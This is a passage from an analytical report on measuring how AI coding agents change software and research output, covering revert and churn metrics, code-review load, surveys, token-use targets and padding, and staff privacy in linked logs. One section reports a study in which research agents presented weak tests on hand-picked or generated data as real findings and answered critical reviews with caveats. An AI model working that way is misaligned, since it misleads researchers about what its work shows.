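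| Measure | Formula | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Churn | New lines that someone rewrites, deletes or reverts within *w* days ÷ all new lines merged | Bad code that nobody touches; it also counts improvements as waste |
| Revert rate | Changes that a later change undoes within *w* days ÷ all changes merged | Faults that people repair with a new change |
| Change failure rate | Deployments that need an immediate repair ÷ all deployments | Faults that don't show at once, and code that never goes live |
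| Recovery time | Median time from a failed deployment to a working service | How often deployments fail |

Organisations define the failure rate differently. DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud that surveys software teams, divides failures by deployments, while the CD Foundation, an industry group for software delivery, divides them by changes. If a team makes ten deployments of ten changes each and one deployment fails because of one bad change, the failure rate is 10% by deployment and 1% by change.

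When agents increase the number of changes in each deployment, deployments fail more often even if the code is no worse. If 1% of changes are bad enough to break a deployment, a deployment of ten changes fails 9.6% of the time, and a deployment of twenty fails 18.2% of the time.

**A fixed time window can make code look better when output is growing.** Suppose a team undoes 4% of each month's changes in each of the first three months, counting the month it merges them, or 12% in all. If the team merges 100 changes a month, an analyst looking back over three months finds 24 of 300 undone, or 8%. If it instead merges 100, then 200, then 400, the analyst finds 44 of 700, or 6.3%. The code is equally good in both cases, but when output grows, more of the changes are recent and the team has had less time to undo them.

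The analyst should therefore track every change for the same length of time and leave out changes too recent to have been tracked that long. Two weeks is long enough to catch code that breaks something, but not code that other people later find impossible to build on, so it makes sense to report results for both a short window and a long one. For research code, the long window should probably extend past the next core training run, because people often first depend on the change then.

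### A company that doubled its pull requests

He and colleagues, whose estimates of AI's effect on output appeared earlier, also looked at what happened to the code afterwards. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

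The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%, so the increase didn't come from splitting the same work into smaller pull requests. The share that the company merged drifted down from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues call essentially flat. This only modestly reduces the increase per active developer, from 2.09 times as many pull requests to about 1.95 times as many merged ones (2.09 × 85 ÷ 91).

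Reverts didn't increase as a share of pull requests. Reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4 at April 2026 levels of AI use, while all pull requests rose by a factor of 1.8. He and colleagues warn that growing volume dilutes the revert share, as in the example above, but the effect is probably small here. Volume across the company grew by a factor of 3.1 in a little over a year, or roughly 8% a month. If people usually revert a bad change within a month, that growth could hide a slight rise in the revert rate but not a doubling.

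Bug fixes are harder to interpret. They rose 2.6 times per developer, while new features rose 2.1 times. Fixes started at 2.9 of 21.2 pull requests a month, so their share grew from about one in seven to one in five. The added fixes could be for old faults that nobody had time to repair, or for new ones that AI introduced. The company's issue tracker would help to tell which, but He and colleagues didn't have it.

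He and colleagues ran an indirect test instead. If AI-written code were faulty, its author should soon have to fix it. Within seven days of merging a pull request labelled as AI-written, the author was about five percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other pull requests. But the author was also about five points more likely to open a new feature, which faulty code wouldn't cause. So people who had just merged AI-written code were busier in general rather than especially busy with repairs. The test can't detect repairs made by a colleague, or any made after the 14 days they checked.

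The gain also became more expensive. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer a month, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7 times, so the AI cost of each pull request went up more than tenfold. (OpenAI's median researcher now uses nearly three times that monthly amount in a day.)

He et al. conclude that quality didn't suddenly drop, but they can't rule out problems that emerge more slowly, because they didn't measure defects, incidents or how hard the code is to maintain.

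### Fewer people read each change

The clearest downside at the company was that each code reviewer's load roughly doubled, because the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

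The percentages understate the growth in pull requests without a human reviewer because the total number of pull requests grew so much. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 a year later. On that scale, the number without a human reviewer rose from about 11 to about 99, a ninefold increase.

This weakens the reassuring result on reverts, since people can only revert a fault they notice. If 10% of changes are faulty and people notice 60% of the faults, they revert 6% of changes, the same share as if 15% were faulty and they noticed 40%. A flat revert rate is good evidence of steady quality only if people, users or automated tests are still checking as thoroughly as before. Automated reviewers may well make up for some of the lost attention, but He and colleagues point out that researchers are only beginning to evaluate them.

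After accounting for author, month and size, AI-written pull requests that people reviewed took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to merging, and they drew 9% more human comments. The company cleared its queue partly by letting more changes skip human review. The slowest tenth of pull requests that got a written human comment still took at least 73 hours from start to finish in 2026, compared with about 63 before the rush.

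Studies of other code give a mixed picture. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests from all five coding agents studied merged faster on average than human ones, though those from four of the five drew more comments. These results differ from He and colleagues', perhaps because people give agents simpler tasks that need less review. Pull requests can also merge quickly because nobody reviewed them. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without an explicit review. Contributors who owned little of the code got such requests approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did.

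The study closest to AI research is *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers public repositories from 224 organisations, including 179 prominent AI developers. Throughout the study period, about 80% of pull requests without visible AI use had a human review. For those with visible AI use, the rate was a median of 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for much of it. Human comments per thousand lines also declined, so reviewers may be paying less attention to each line they review. Developers may review their private research code more or less thoroughly than their public code.

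### From lines of code to releases

Code still has to be released after it is merged. Demirer and colleagues followed the GitHub developers described earlier through each stage between writing code and releasing software, which amounts to a milestone funnel for software. The table gives the combined effect of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

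| What they counted | Multiple of the level before adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files touched | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Developers wrote about 13 times as many lines for each release as before. Some of that is probably verbose code, but Demirer and colleagues think the main cause is that people still have to review, combine and release what the tools produce. They put the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort at 0.25, low enough that even unlimited code would raise final output by only a limited amount.

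The release count doesn't measure how much each release contains. A project that publishes every month and doubles the number of features in each version still has one release a month. The 30% may therefore understate the increase in developers' finished work, just as counting released models would understate a frontier developer's research.

Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps increased sharply on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, and modestly on Google Play, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise. On the App Store, the share of new apps that got fewer than ten ratings in that time rose from about 79% to 86%.

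The additional apps were not necessarily all worthless. If the number of new apps doubled from 40,000 to 80,000 a month, the number reaching ten ratings would still rise by a third, from 8,400 to 11,200. Demirer and colleagues give two possible reasons for the flat total, which their data can't separate: the extra apps may be poor, or people may take time to discover them. They could infer quality only from ratings and downloads, and they had no data on software that companies build for internal use, which includes most of a frontier developer's research code.

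### Surveys and vendors' figures

DORA's annual surveys cover developers around the world but rely on what people report about their own teams. *State of AI Native Delivery 2026* (2026), a report by the software vendor Encore, compares the 2024 and 2025 editions. In 2024, DORA estimated that each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 1.5% fall in throughput, meaning how much and how fast teams deliver, and a 7.2% fall in stability. In 2025, the link with throughput turned positive, but the link with stability stayed negative. Google Cloud argues that this is because more changes cause instability unless teams have strong automated tests and quick feedback.

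DORA is part of Google, which sells AI coding tools, so its finding that AI use is associated with less stable software is more credible than a flattering one would be. The association doesn't show that AI causes the instability, because pressure to ship may lead teams both to adopt AI and to break things. Nathen Harvey of DORA told TechTarget that he wasn't surprised to see throughput improve before stability, since there is always pressure to move faster.

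DORA's measures have also changed, which affects comparisons between years. In 2024, DORA added a deployment rework rate, the share of deployments that are unplanned repairs after an incident, and it now groups recovery time under throughput instead of stability. A team that repairs failures faster therefore now improves its throughput score rather than its stability score.

DORA's June 2026 report on returns from AI investment predicts that many organisations' productivity will dip before they gain anything. @IT's *「生成AIは失敗だった？」 コーディング／開発現場で生産性が下がる3つの理由* (2026), a Japanese trade article, reports that DORA attributes the dip to the time people need to learn the tools, the work of checking AI-written code, and bottlenecks in testing and approval. That may be right, but the prediction is hard to disprove at any company that hasn't gained yet, because the gains could still come later.

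Several vendors have published similar figures, and each sells a product that its figures help to promote. Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* reports 98% more merged pull requests with AI assistants but flat delivery across the organisation. The figures come from Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, and not from DORA. CircleCI (2026), which sells automated testing, found that average daily test and build runs on its platform rose 59% in a year, while the median team's rose only 4%, so a small group of teams accounts for most of the increase. Runs are also a poor measure of output, because a change that fails its tests three times adds at least three runs.

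In InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026), Spotify says that its monthly merged changes more than doubled and that it responded by reviewing its testing, monitoring and ability to roll changes back.

### Is AI-written code getting better?

Evidence on older agents leans against them, though newer tools may be better. He and colleagues cite *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (Popescu, Gros and colleagues, 2026) for the finding that agent-written code churns more than human code. (One of its co-authors works at GitHub, which sells a coding agent.) An earlier study, which He also worked on, found that quality suffered as speed rose in open-source projects that adopted Cursor. But He and colleagues also cite a controlled experiment in which developers who later extended code written with AI's help found it no harder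 to maintain.

Anthropic makes the strongest claim for improvement. It reports that many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly equal by June 2026. Anthropic expected it to become better than human code within the year. But these are opinions, Anthropic acknowledges that its staff don't all agree, and it sells Claude.

Anthropic has harder evidence on code review. It looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its public chat service, and estimated that its automated Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of those bugs before the code went live. That is a real achievement, since human engineers had written the code and missed them.

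The result does not include how many harmless changes the reviewer would also have flagged. A reviewer that flagged every change would have caught every bug but been useless. The result also comes from a live product, where faults eventually cause incidents, while research code often has no comparable sign that something is wrong.

When engineers merge more code, the total number of faults can grow even if AI-written code has no more faults per line than human code. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If faults per line stayed the same, a reviewer who caught a third of them would still leave 5.3 times as many as before. Keeping the number constant would require catching seven out of eight. The actual increase is probably smaller, because much of the extra code may be tests or long-winded versions of simple code, which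 could have fewer faults per line.

### When the code works and the research is wrong

A mistake in a live service usually causes a visible failure, but a mistake in training code may only make a model slightly worse or make a bad idea look good. Suppose the filter that Petra's agent wrote had also accidentally removed the hardest problems from the maths test. All her runs would complete, the scores would rise a little, and Omar would copy the filter into the core training run. Churn, reverts and failed deployments would all be zero despite the mistake.

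If somebody found the mistake three months later, the joined records would help. The commit hashes would show which runs had used the faulty code, so the team could rerun those and withdraw the results that depended on them. The software measures can then be adapted to research:

| In software | In machine learning research |
|---|---|
| Churn | Share of completed experiments that someone has to rerun because of an error |
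| Revert rate | Share of adopted changes that the team later removes from the training recipe because they don't help |
| Change failure rate | Share of training runs that need a repair or a restart |
| Recovery time | Time from a bug entering the code until the team has rerun or withdrawn every result it affected |

Measuring research also requires a replication rate, the share of positive results that hold up when someone repeats the experiment. This rate can fall even if every line of code is correct. Suppose a team tests 100 ideas, of which 10 really work. Its experiments detect 80% of the ideas that work, and 5% of the others look good by chance. The team gets 8 true results and 4.5 false ones on average, so 64% would hold up. Agents then let the team test 300 ideas, but the additional ones are weaker, and only 15 of the 300 work. The team gets 12 true results and about 14 false ones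 on average, so 46% would hold up.

Positive results have gone up by 110% and true ones by 50%. If the team repeated each promising experiment once and kept only those that succeeded twice, it would have about 9.6 true results and 0.7 false ones. The repeats would add about 26 experiments to the 300, or 9%. An overstretched team might easily skip that step, and its joined records would then show more than twice as many results from AI use.

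Work that runs without errors but answers the question badly is the hardest failure to measure. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested for this with two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of each paper, six days, $3,000 of model credits and access to processors, and asked it to write its own paper. The original researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agent's work.

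The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions much like the authors' own, but tested them on small datasets they had hand-picked or generated, then presented negative results from these weak tests as real findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

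Checking alone didn't solve the problem. The agents sent their drafts through dozens of rounds of AI review. Their own reviews never recommended acceptance and raised many of the faults that the human authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats when they should have redesigned the experiments.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Conference reviewing is also inconsistent. NeurIPS has twice given the same papers to two committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of decisions. A narrow rejection would therefore mean little, but scores this low from reviewers who were confident or certain are stronger evidence. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, it failed in nearly all the same ways.

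Both companies have since released stronger models, so the result may already be out of date. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models on more papers. The test also asked agents to run a whole project alone, whereas in most teams a researcher like Petra would have noticed the weak datasets on the first day. Her correction would have taken a few minutes and left almost no trace in the telemetry.

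## What happens to usage data when staff are told to use AI?

Petra uses a few hundred tokens when she corrects an agent, but may use millions when she leaves one running overnight. As long as nobody judges her by her token count, she has no reason to prefer the overnight run. In 2025 and 2026 several large companies gave their staff such a reason by setting targets for AI use, ranking people by tokens or expecting everyone to use AI. Usage logs from those companies reflect how people responded to that pressure as well as how they worked.

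### Targets, budgets and leaderboards

An employee at Meta built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics", which ranked the company's more than 85,000 staff by tokens and gave the heaviest users titles such as "Token Legend". *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) reported that staff used over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days and that the top user used 281 billion, about 400 times the average. Some people kept agents working for hours to raise their totals. The employee took the leaderboard down two days after the press wrote about it, and Meta denied having asked for its removal. Meta had already told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026.

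Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week and tracked their token use on internal leaderboards. Staff responded by using MeshClaw, an in-house tool for building agents, to automate unnecessary tasks, according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*. ("Tokenmaxxing" is industry slang for running up token use.) In May 2026 the company confirmed that it had shut down one ranking, KiroRank, which employees had built informally. Mint's *Amazon tells staff to stop using AI just to use AI* quotes a senior vice president, Dave Treadwell, asking staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI".

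Other companies expected staff to spend a certain amount on AI. Salesforce set a monthly minimum, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer on $500,000 a year didn't use at least $250,000 worth of tokens.

OpenAI, the case closest to frontier research, also had an employee leaderboard, Munis reports. Its top user used 210 billion tokens in one week in March 2026. At $5 per million tokens, the price Munis uses for Meta, that would be about $1 million, though the true cost was probably lower because providers charge less for text that an agent sends repeatedly. The median OpenAI researcher was then using about $14 of AI a day. Munis doesn't report that anyone at OpenAI padded their usage, but the leaderboard makes the later growth in OpenAI's usage figures a little harder to interpret.

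By summer, some companies were pressing staff to use less AI instead of more. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that Meta, Uber and AT&T were capping staff use. Uber had spent its whole 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months. Someone who padded her token count in April might therefore have been hiding use in July, so her recorded tokens would rise and fall even if her work never changed.

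### Goodhart's law and the rest of the job

The British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, warned that a statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in *Photons = Tokens*, 2026). The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Token counts can stop tracking output in several ways. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) cites work by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant that separates selection, causal intervention and adversarial behaviour. A manager who promotes the people who use the most tokens will select some whose counts are high for odd reasons, such as including a whole code repository in every request. A manager who orders everyone to use more tokens is intervening, which won't increase output if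 the two had risen together only because busy projects raise both. Padding, where staff use extra tokens just to raise their counts, is adversarial. Only padding involves dishonesty, so a company can spoil its measure even if all its staff behave well.

There is good evidence that token use was a poor measure of output even before anyone gamed it. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) linked five weeks of token use to the code commits of 404 engineers at JetBrains, which makes programming tools and set no target for AI use. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, the week at the 90th percentile of token use had 39 to 240 times as many tokens as the week at the 10th. When an engineer used twice as many tokens as usual, commits were only about 10% higher. Even if the extra tokens caused the whole increase, a target that doubled everyone's use would raise commits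 by about 10% (95% interval 2% to 25%).

Targets also affect the parts of a job that nobody measures. In Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's 1991 model, a worker divides her effort among several tasks, and her employer can measure only some of them. Rewarding a measured task draws effort away from the others.

Suppose an hour of running agents is worth 1 to the company and an hour of carefully reading results is worth 2, but the logs record only the agent use. A researcher on a plain salary spends 20 hours a week on each, for a total value of 60. A bonus for AI use moves her to 30 hours of agents and 10 of reading, for a total of 50. Her logged use has risen by half, while the value of her week has fallen by a sixth. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that if the neglected work matters enough, the employer may do best to pay a fixed salary with no bonus for either task, even if it can measure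 one of them perfectly. Research looks like that kind of job, since Petra's two most important decisions barely showed up in her telemetry.

### A company that counted queries

The best evidence on how staff respond to a usage target comes from a medical-device company in China. In March 2025 it gave about 5,000 office, sales and technical staff an AI assistant, and by the end of the month only 14.8% had tried it. The company then required each of them to make 200 queries a month. It warned people who missed the target once and fined repeat offenders 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) analysed the text and time of every query.

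The mandate got people to try the tool, and 59.1% had done so by the end of June. But 12% of active users' monthly query totals were exactly 200, and 95% were no higher than 220. Staff sent 7–8% of a month's queries on each of its last workdays, compared with about 3% on a day in the first half. Based on a language model's labels and a simple check for repeats, 31% of queries were off-task or exact copies of the same person's earlier ones. The model's labels agreed well with human labels on a sample of 1,000 queries.

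That 31% is probably too low an estimate of padding. Some people may have repeated a query to get a better answer, but anyone who reworded a pointless work question each time would have passed both checks. Staff at an AI company could have an agent write 200 different, plausible queries in a minute.

In July 2025 headquarters halved the target to 100, but announced the change in a memo that some branches read as a guideline. As a result, 27 branches switched at various times and 15 kept enforcing the old target all year. Gong and colleagues used this unplanned difference to compare branches under the two targets.

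| Per person per month | Effect of the lower target |
|---|---|
| All queries | 28.7 fewer (−30%) |
| Repeated or off-task queries | 26.0 fewer |
| Other work queries | 2.7 fewer, indistinguishable from zero |
| Sales, for sales staff only | 7% higher (95% interval 1% to 14%) |

About 90% of the lost queries were unnecessary. The rise in sales fits Holmström and Milgrom's model, because people who no longer had to fill a quota had more time to sell. But Gong and colleagues could measure sales for only about 500 people in eight branches, and they can't separate the effect of the time saved from the effect of better use of the tool.

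### How the records change

Padding is only one of the ways in which pressure changes the data.

| What staff do | Effect on usage logs | Effect on milestone counts |
|---|---|---|
| Send pointless queries or invent tasks | More sessions and tokens | None |
| Leave agents running idle | Many more agent hours | None |
| Split one change into several | Little | More merged changes |
| Move existing use to logged tools | A sudden rise | None |
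| Hide use where managers cap or dislike it | A fall | None, so the work looks unaided |

Pointless work can also inflate the records of both AI use and output. Shopifreaks' *Meta's Claudeonomics AI token leaderboard was taken down* (2026), a second-hand newsletter account, mentions reports that Meta staff told agents to make meaningless code changes. An agent that does this raises both its owner's token count and her number of merged changes, so the linked records would make AI use look productive when it had produced nothing useful. An analyst who assumes that padding always weakens the link between use and output could therefore be badly wrong.

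Splitting is easier to detect, because it changes the number of commits but not the number of lines. It also doesn't always happen. At a company with a target for merged pull requests, He and colleagues found that the typical pull request got larger.

The JetBrains data show how much previously unrecorded AI use a target could add to the logs. The company's gateway, which doesn't cover chatbots, recorded no use by 178 of the 584 engineers in the original sample. Those engineers had committed slightly more than the recorded users in the preceding weeks, although that gap could be chance. Some of them may well have been using AI elsewhere. If JetBrains set a target based on gateway use, those engineers would probably switch to the gateway, and its log would record them as new adopters even though they were doing the same work as before.

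Hidden use is the hardest to count because it leaves no record. In the JetBrains survey, 55% of the 299 people who answered had handled material they suspected a colleague had made with AI, which suggests that people don't always mention it. Heavy users who hide their use are counted as light users, which shrinks the measured difference between the groups, just as the bad links described earlier do.

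### What padding does to the slope

An analyst who wants to know how output rises with AI use fits a line through the data and reports its slope. Suppose the truth is

output = a + b × useful use + everything else

and the log contains

logged use = useful use + padding

If padding is unrelated to useful use and to everything else that affects output, then

measured slope = b × λ, where λ = variance of useful use ÷ (variance of useful use + variance of padding)

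The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so it measures how much people differ. Statisticians call λ the reliability ratio. If padding and useful use have the same variance among staff, λ is one half and the measured slope is half the true one.

| Spread of padding compared with spread of useful use (standard deviations) | λ | Measured slope if the true slope is 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
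| None | 1 | 0.20 |
| Half as wide | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Equal | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Twice as wide | 0.2 | 0.04 |

As with bad links, a larger sample doesn't remove the error. The total amount of padding doesn't affect the slope, so it would still be correct if every researcher ran an idle agent for exactly three hours a day.

Comparing each person's weeks with one another controls well for skill, but it can make the padding problem worse. Suppose useful use has a variance of 3 between people and 1 from week to week, while padding has a variance of 1, all from week to week. Across all people and weeks, λ (the share of variance in recorded use that comes from useful use) is 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8. Giving each person their own baseline removes the variance between people, so λ falls to 1 ÷ 2, or 0.5. If padding is a steady habit, the baseline removes it too, and the comparison improves.

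Agarwal and colleagues encountered the same bias when they estimated how tokens rise with work, using commits as a rough measure of work. The slope was 0.26 with commits alone and 0.48 when they used lines changed as a second measure of work, using a technique called instrumental variables. If noise in the commit counts explains the whole difference, λ was about 0.54. This correction works only if the errors in the two measures are independent. Errors in measures of AI use often aren't, because an idle agent raises tokens, hours and sessions all at once.

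### When weaker performers pad more

So far padding has been unrelated to ability. But people worried about their reviews have more reason to pad, and they may be the ones with fewer results. Here are four invented researchers, two strong and two weaker, for whom each useful daily hour of agent time actually adds half a result a year.

| | Results without AI | Useful hours | Padded hours | Logged hours | Results |
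|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| Ben | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Carla | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Dev | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 6 |

A line fitted to useful hours has a slope of +0.5, which is correct. A line fitted to logged hours has a slope of −0.7, so an analyst would conclude that every hour of agent time costs the company most of a result. In general, when useful use is unrelated to both padding and skill,

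measured slope = (b × variance of useful use + covariance of padding with results without AI) ÷ (variance of useful use + variance of padding)

The covariance is negative when weaker performers pad more. Here it is −4. Adding the 0.5 × 1 from useful use gives −3.5, and dividing by 1 + 4 gives −0.7.

Comparing each person's AI use with their own baseline would fix the problem in this example, because Carla and Dev each pad their use by a constant amount. It wouldn't help if people pad more in their bad weeks, when they most need to look busy.

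Gong and colleagues found something like this among sales staff, even after allowing for each person's baseline and for the month. A hundred extra work-related queries went with about 1.8% higher sales, and a hundred extra repeated or off-task ones with about 2.5% lower sales. The total number of queries had no clear relation to sales at all. A company that kept only the totals would probably have decided that the assistant made no difference. (These are associations, and a salesperson may pad because he is having a bad month.)

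### What the company would like the number to be

Some employers also have reason to want high usage figures. Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, points out that Amazon, Microsoft and Meta are heavily invested in the technology they were encouraging staff to use. The three companies also tell investors that customers use up new AI chips as fast as the companies can install them. The analyst Gil Luria, whom Roytburg interviewed, didn't think the companies' own use made up an outsized share of AI revenue. However, O'Brien (2026), in *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad*, writes that the trend of heavy token use at work raised revenue for Anthropic and OpenAI.

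A frontier developer has a stronger version of this interest because it sells the agents its researchers use, and investors pay for fast progress. But it also has a reason to prefer low numbers. Anthropic's policy ties stronger safeguards to a doubling in the pace of progress, and proposals such as IFP's would attach consequences to crossing a threshold. The same company may therefore want to show investors a large figure and put a small one in a safety report, and it can do both without altering any record.

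| Figure | Choice that makes it larger | Choice that makes it smaller |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of code | Include scripts and experiments | Count only production code |
| Agent time | Include waiting | Count only active work |
| Adoption | Anyone who used an agent this week | Anyone above a high token threshold |
| Pace of progress | Compare with a slow period | Compare with the fastest earlier period |

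When the engineer Steve Yegge called AI adoption at Google shallow, the company replied that 40,000 of its staff used agents weekly, and Yegge proposed a threshold of four million tokens a day. Agarwal and colleagues think both sides could be right. At JetBrains, the heaviest third of users accounted for 79% of all tokens, so a company can have many weekly users and few heavy ones.

No public evidence shows that a frontier developer has deliberately slanted its figures. Anthropic has published caveats that make its own code figures less impressive, although the public version of its August report was vaguer than the private one about how close the acceleration was to a factor of two. Padded usage data would make it harder to judge whether a company had slanted its figures. If a safety threshold depended on agent hours, a company that crossed it could claim that many of the hours were idle,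 and outsiders couldn't check without the logs.

### Defences and their limits

The simplest way to avoid padded figures is not to set individual targets. Anthropic says that it doesn't reward people for how many lines of code they write, and that staff produce more code simply because they use AI to write it. If so, its code figures should contain less padding than those of a company with quotas. But the statement doesn't mention tokens or agent hours.

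Staff may not believe such assurances. Amazon told employees that token counts wouldn't affect their reviews, but some told the Financial Times that managers were looking at the counts anyway. Employees also created both KiroRank and Claudeonomics, so a company can end up with a ranking that no executive ordered. Dropping every target may mean that many staff don't use the tool, since most staff at the Chinese company didn't touch it until they had to. A lower target is an imperfect compromise. With one in place, repeated and off-task queries fell to 18% of the total, but 11% of active users' monthly totals were still exactly 100.

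Keeping the measure secret, or changing it every quarter, makes it harder for staff to target. But secrets leak, and staff who learn they were graded on an undisclosed measure may trust their employer less. Monitoring law may also forbid the secrecy. Changing the measure breaks the time series that a linkage study needs, unless the company keeps collecting every measure and changes only which ones managers see. Even then, an agent left running without useful work inflates most of the measures at once.

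Checking use against outcomes is the most promising defence in principle. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026) describes a simulation in which AI agents were told either to use as many tokens as possible or to get correct results as cheaply as possible. The second group spent far less and did slightly better on verified tasks. However, the instructions nearly guaranteed that result, and the tasks had answers that a computer could check. The paper's proposed policy for employees also penalises defective work, which could easily discourage researchers from trying risky ideas.

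Dividing tokens by output, a common shortcut, doesn't work well either. At JetBrains, an engineer who made twice as many commits as usual used only about 1.2 times as many tokens, so her tokens per commit fell by 40% just because she was busy. In weeks when engineers used a newly released model, they used about 45% more tokens for the same number of commits. Agarwal and colleagues recommend recording which task each session served and following the task to its outcome, the linkage described in earlier sections. But outcomes become targets too. If a developer paid bonuses for changes adopted into the training recipe, researchers would have a reason to propose small, safe ones.

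Amazon's latest guidance combines several of these defences. In a memo published in October 2026, the company called token use and adoption rates "deeply flawed" measures of teams and said it was best to judge people by long-term outcomes. It also told engineers that work which doesn't benefit from AI is "a finding, not a failing", which ought to reduce the pressure to pretend otherwise. Yet The Indian Express' *Amazon discourages employees from 'tokenmaxxing' as AI usage drives up costs* notes that the memo allows staff to use these metrics "with care and judgement" when they think about their careers, which an ambitious engineer could take as advice to keep her numbers up.

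A company's usage records should include the dates of every target, ranking and cap, and the people each one applied to. Gong and colleagues could estimate the effect of the lower target only because they knew which branches had adopted it and in which month.

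## What may a lab record about its own staff?

A list of who worked under which target contains information about named people, and a linked dataset contains far more. An employer that joins agent logs to code changes, jobs and results can reconstruct most of a researcher's week, including parts she never expected anyone to look at. Developers have good reasons to measure how AI changes research, but they seldom need to know which researcher did what.

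### What a joined record reveals

The invented records of Petra's week already show when she started and stopped work, and that four of her jobs crashed. The company could learn much more from the text of her prompts and messages.

| What the company could learn | Where it would come from |
|---|---|
| Working hours, including evenings and days off sick | Times of sessions, commits and jobs |
| Errors | Crashed jobs, reverted changes, corrections to an agent |
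| Unfinished ideas | Abandoned runs, plans typed into a chat model |
| Private questions | Prompts about a visa, a medical symptom or a pay rise |
| Dissent | Complaints to colleagues, a draft memo about a safety problem |

The first two rows need no text. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's telemetry records the length of a prompt but not its words, unless an administrator changes the setting. So a company can count sessions without keeping what people wrote, but it can't sort them by type of work, as described earlier, without letting a model read the transcripts.

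A model can infer a lot about a user from a transcript. When Anthropic studied its customers' Claude Code sessions, a model worked out the user's occupation in about 70% of them from clues such as file names and vocabulary. It rated the user's expertise on a five-point scale based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to check, and who corrected whom. It also scored evidence of failure, including signs of user frustration. Among sessions that ran into trouble, users rated as novices gave up 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

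Anthropic reported these results for large groups of customers. If a lab attached the same labels to a named employee, they would amount to a performance review that no manager had written, and quite possibly an unfair one. Anthropic stresses that the expertise rating applies to one task, so a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner. Suppose Petra has eight sessions on data filters, all rated 5, and eight on a programming language she is learning, all rated 1. Her average would be 3, while a colleague who never tries anything new could average 5.

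Guesses that someone is planning something rare are wrong more often. Suppose 20 of a company's 1,000 staff are planning to resign, and a model that scans everybody's messages flags 95% of them and 5% of the rest. It flags 19 people who are planning to leave and 49 who aren't, so 72% of its flags are wrong.

Dissent is the most sensitive category in the table. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", as Ghaffary reported. Staff who share some of his worries but stay may well discuss them in a work chat or test their arguments on a model. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks and requires large developers to offer them an anonymous internal channel. An employee who uses that channel loses anonymity if the logs show that only one person opened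 the relevant test results the evening before the report.

### A week of work, read by a model

A harmless statistic can depend on sensitive records. To build its R&D Automation Index, the source of the 26% figure, Anthropic had a model go through the Slack messages and other work records of a fifth of its staff in each week of July.

If Anthropic drew each week's sample independently, 59% of staff would have been sampled at least once after four weeks (1 − 0.8⁴). A chat among five people has a 67% chance of including at least one person from that week's sample, in which case the model also reads what the others wrote.

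The published share reveals nothing about individual staff, but the intermediate list of tasks could reveal a good deal. It gives a name, a week and an automation level for each task, so it could be used to rank staff by how much work they hand over to Claude. A manager might read a low ranking as stubbornness, or a high one as a sign that the person's job could be cut.

The index needs only the tasks and their levels, so a company could remove the names as soon as the model had extracted the tasks. But then nobody could ask the people who did the work whether the ratings were right. To allow that check, the company could keep the names for a few weeks where line managers can't access them, then delete them.

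### Safety logs also measure people

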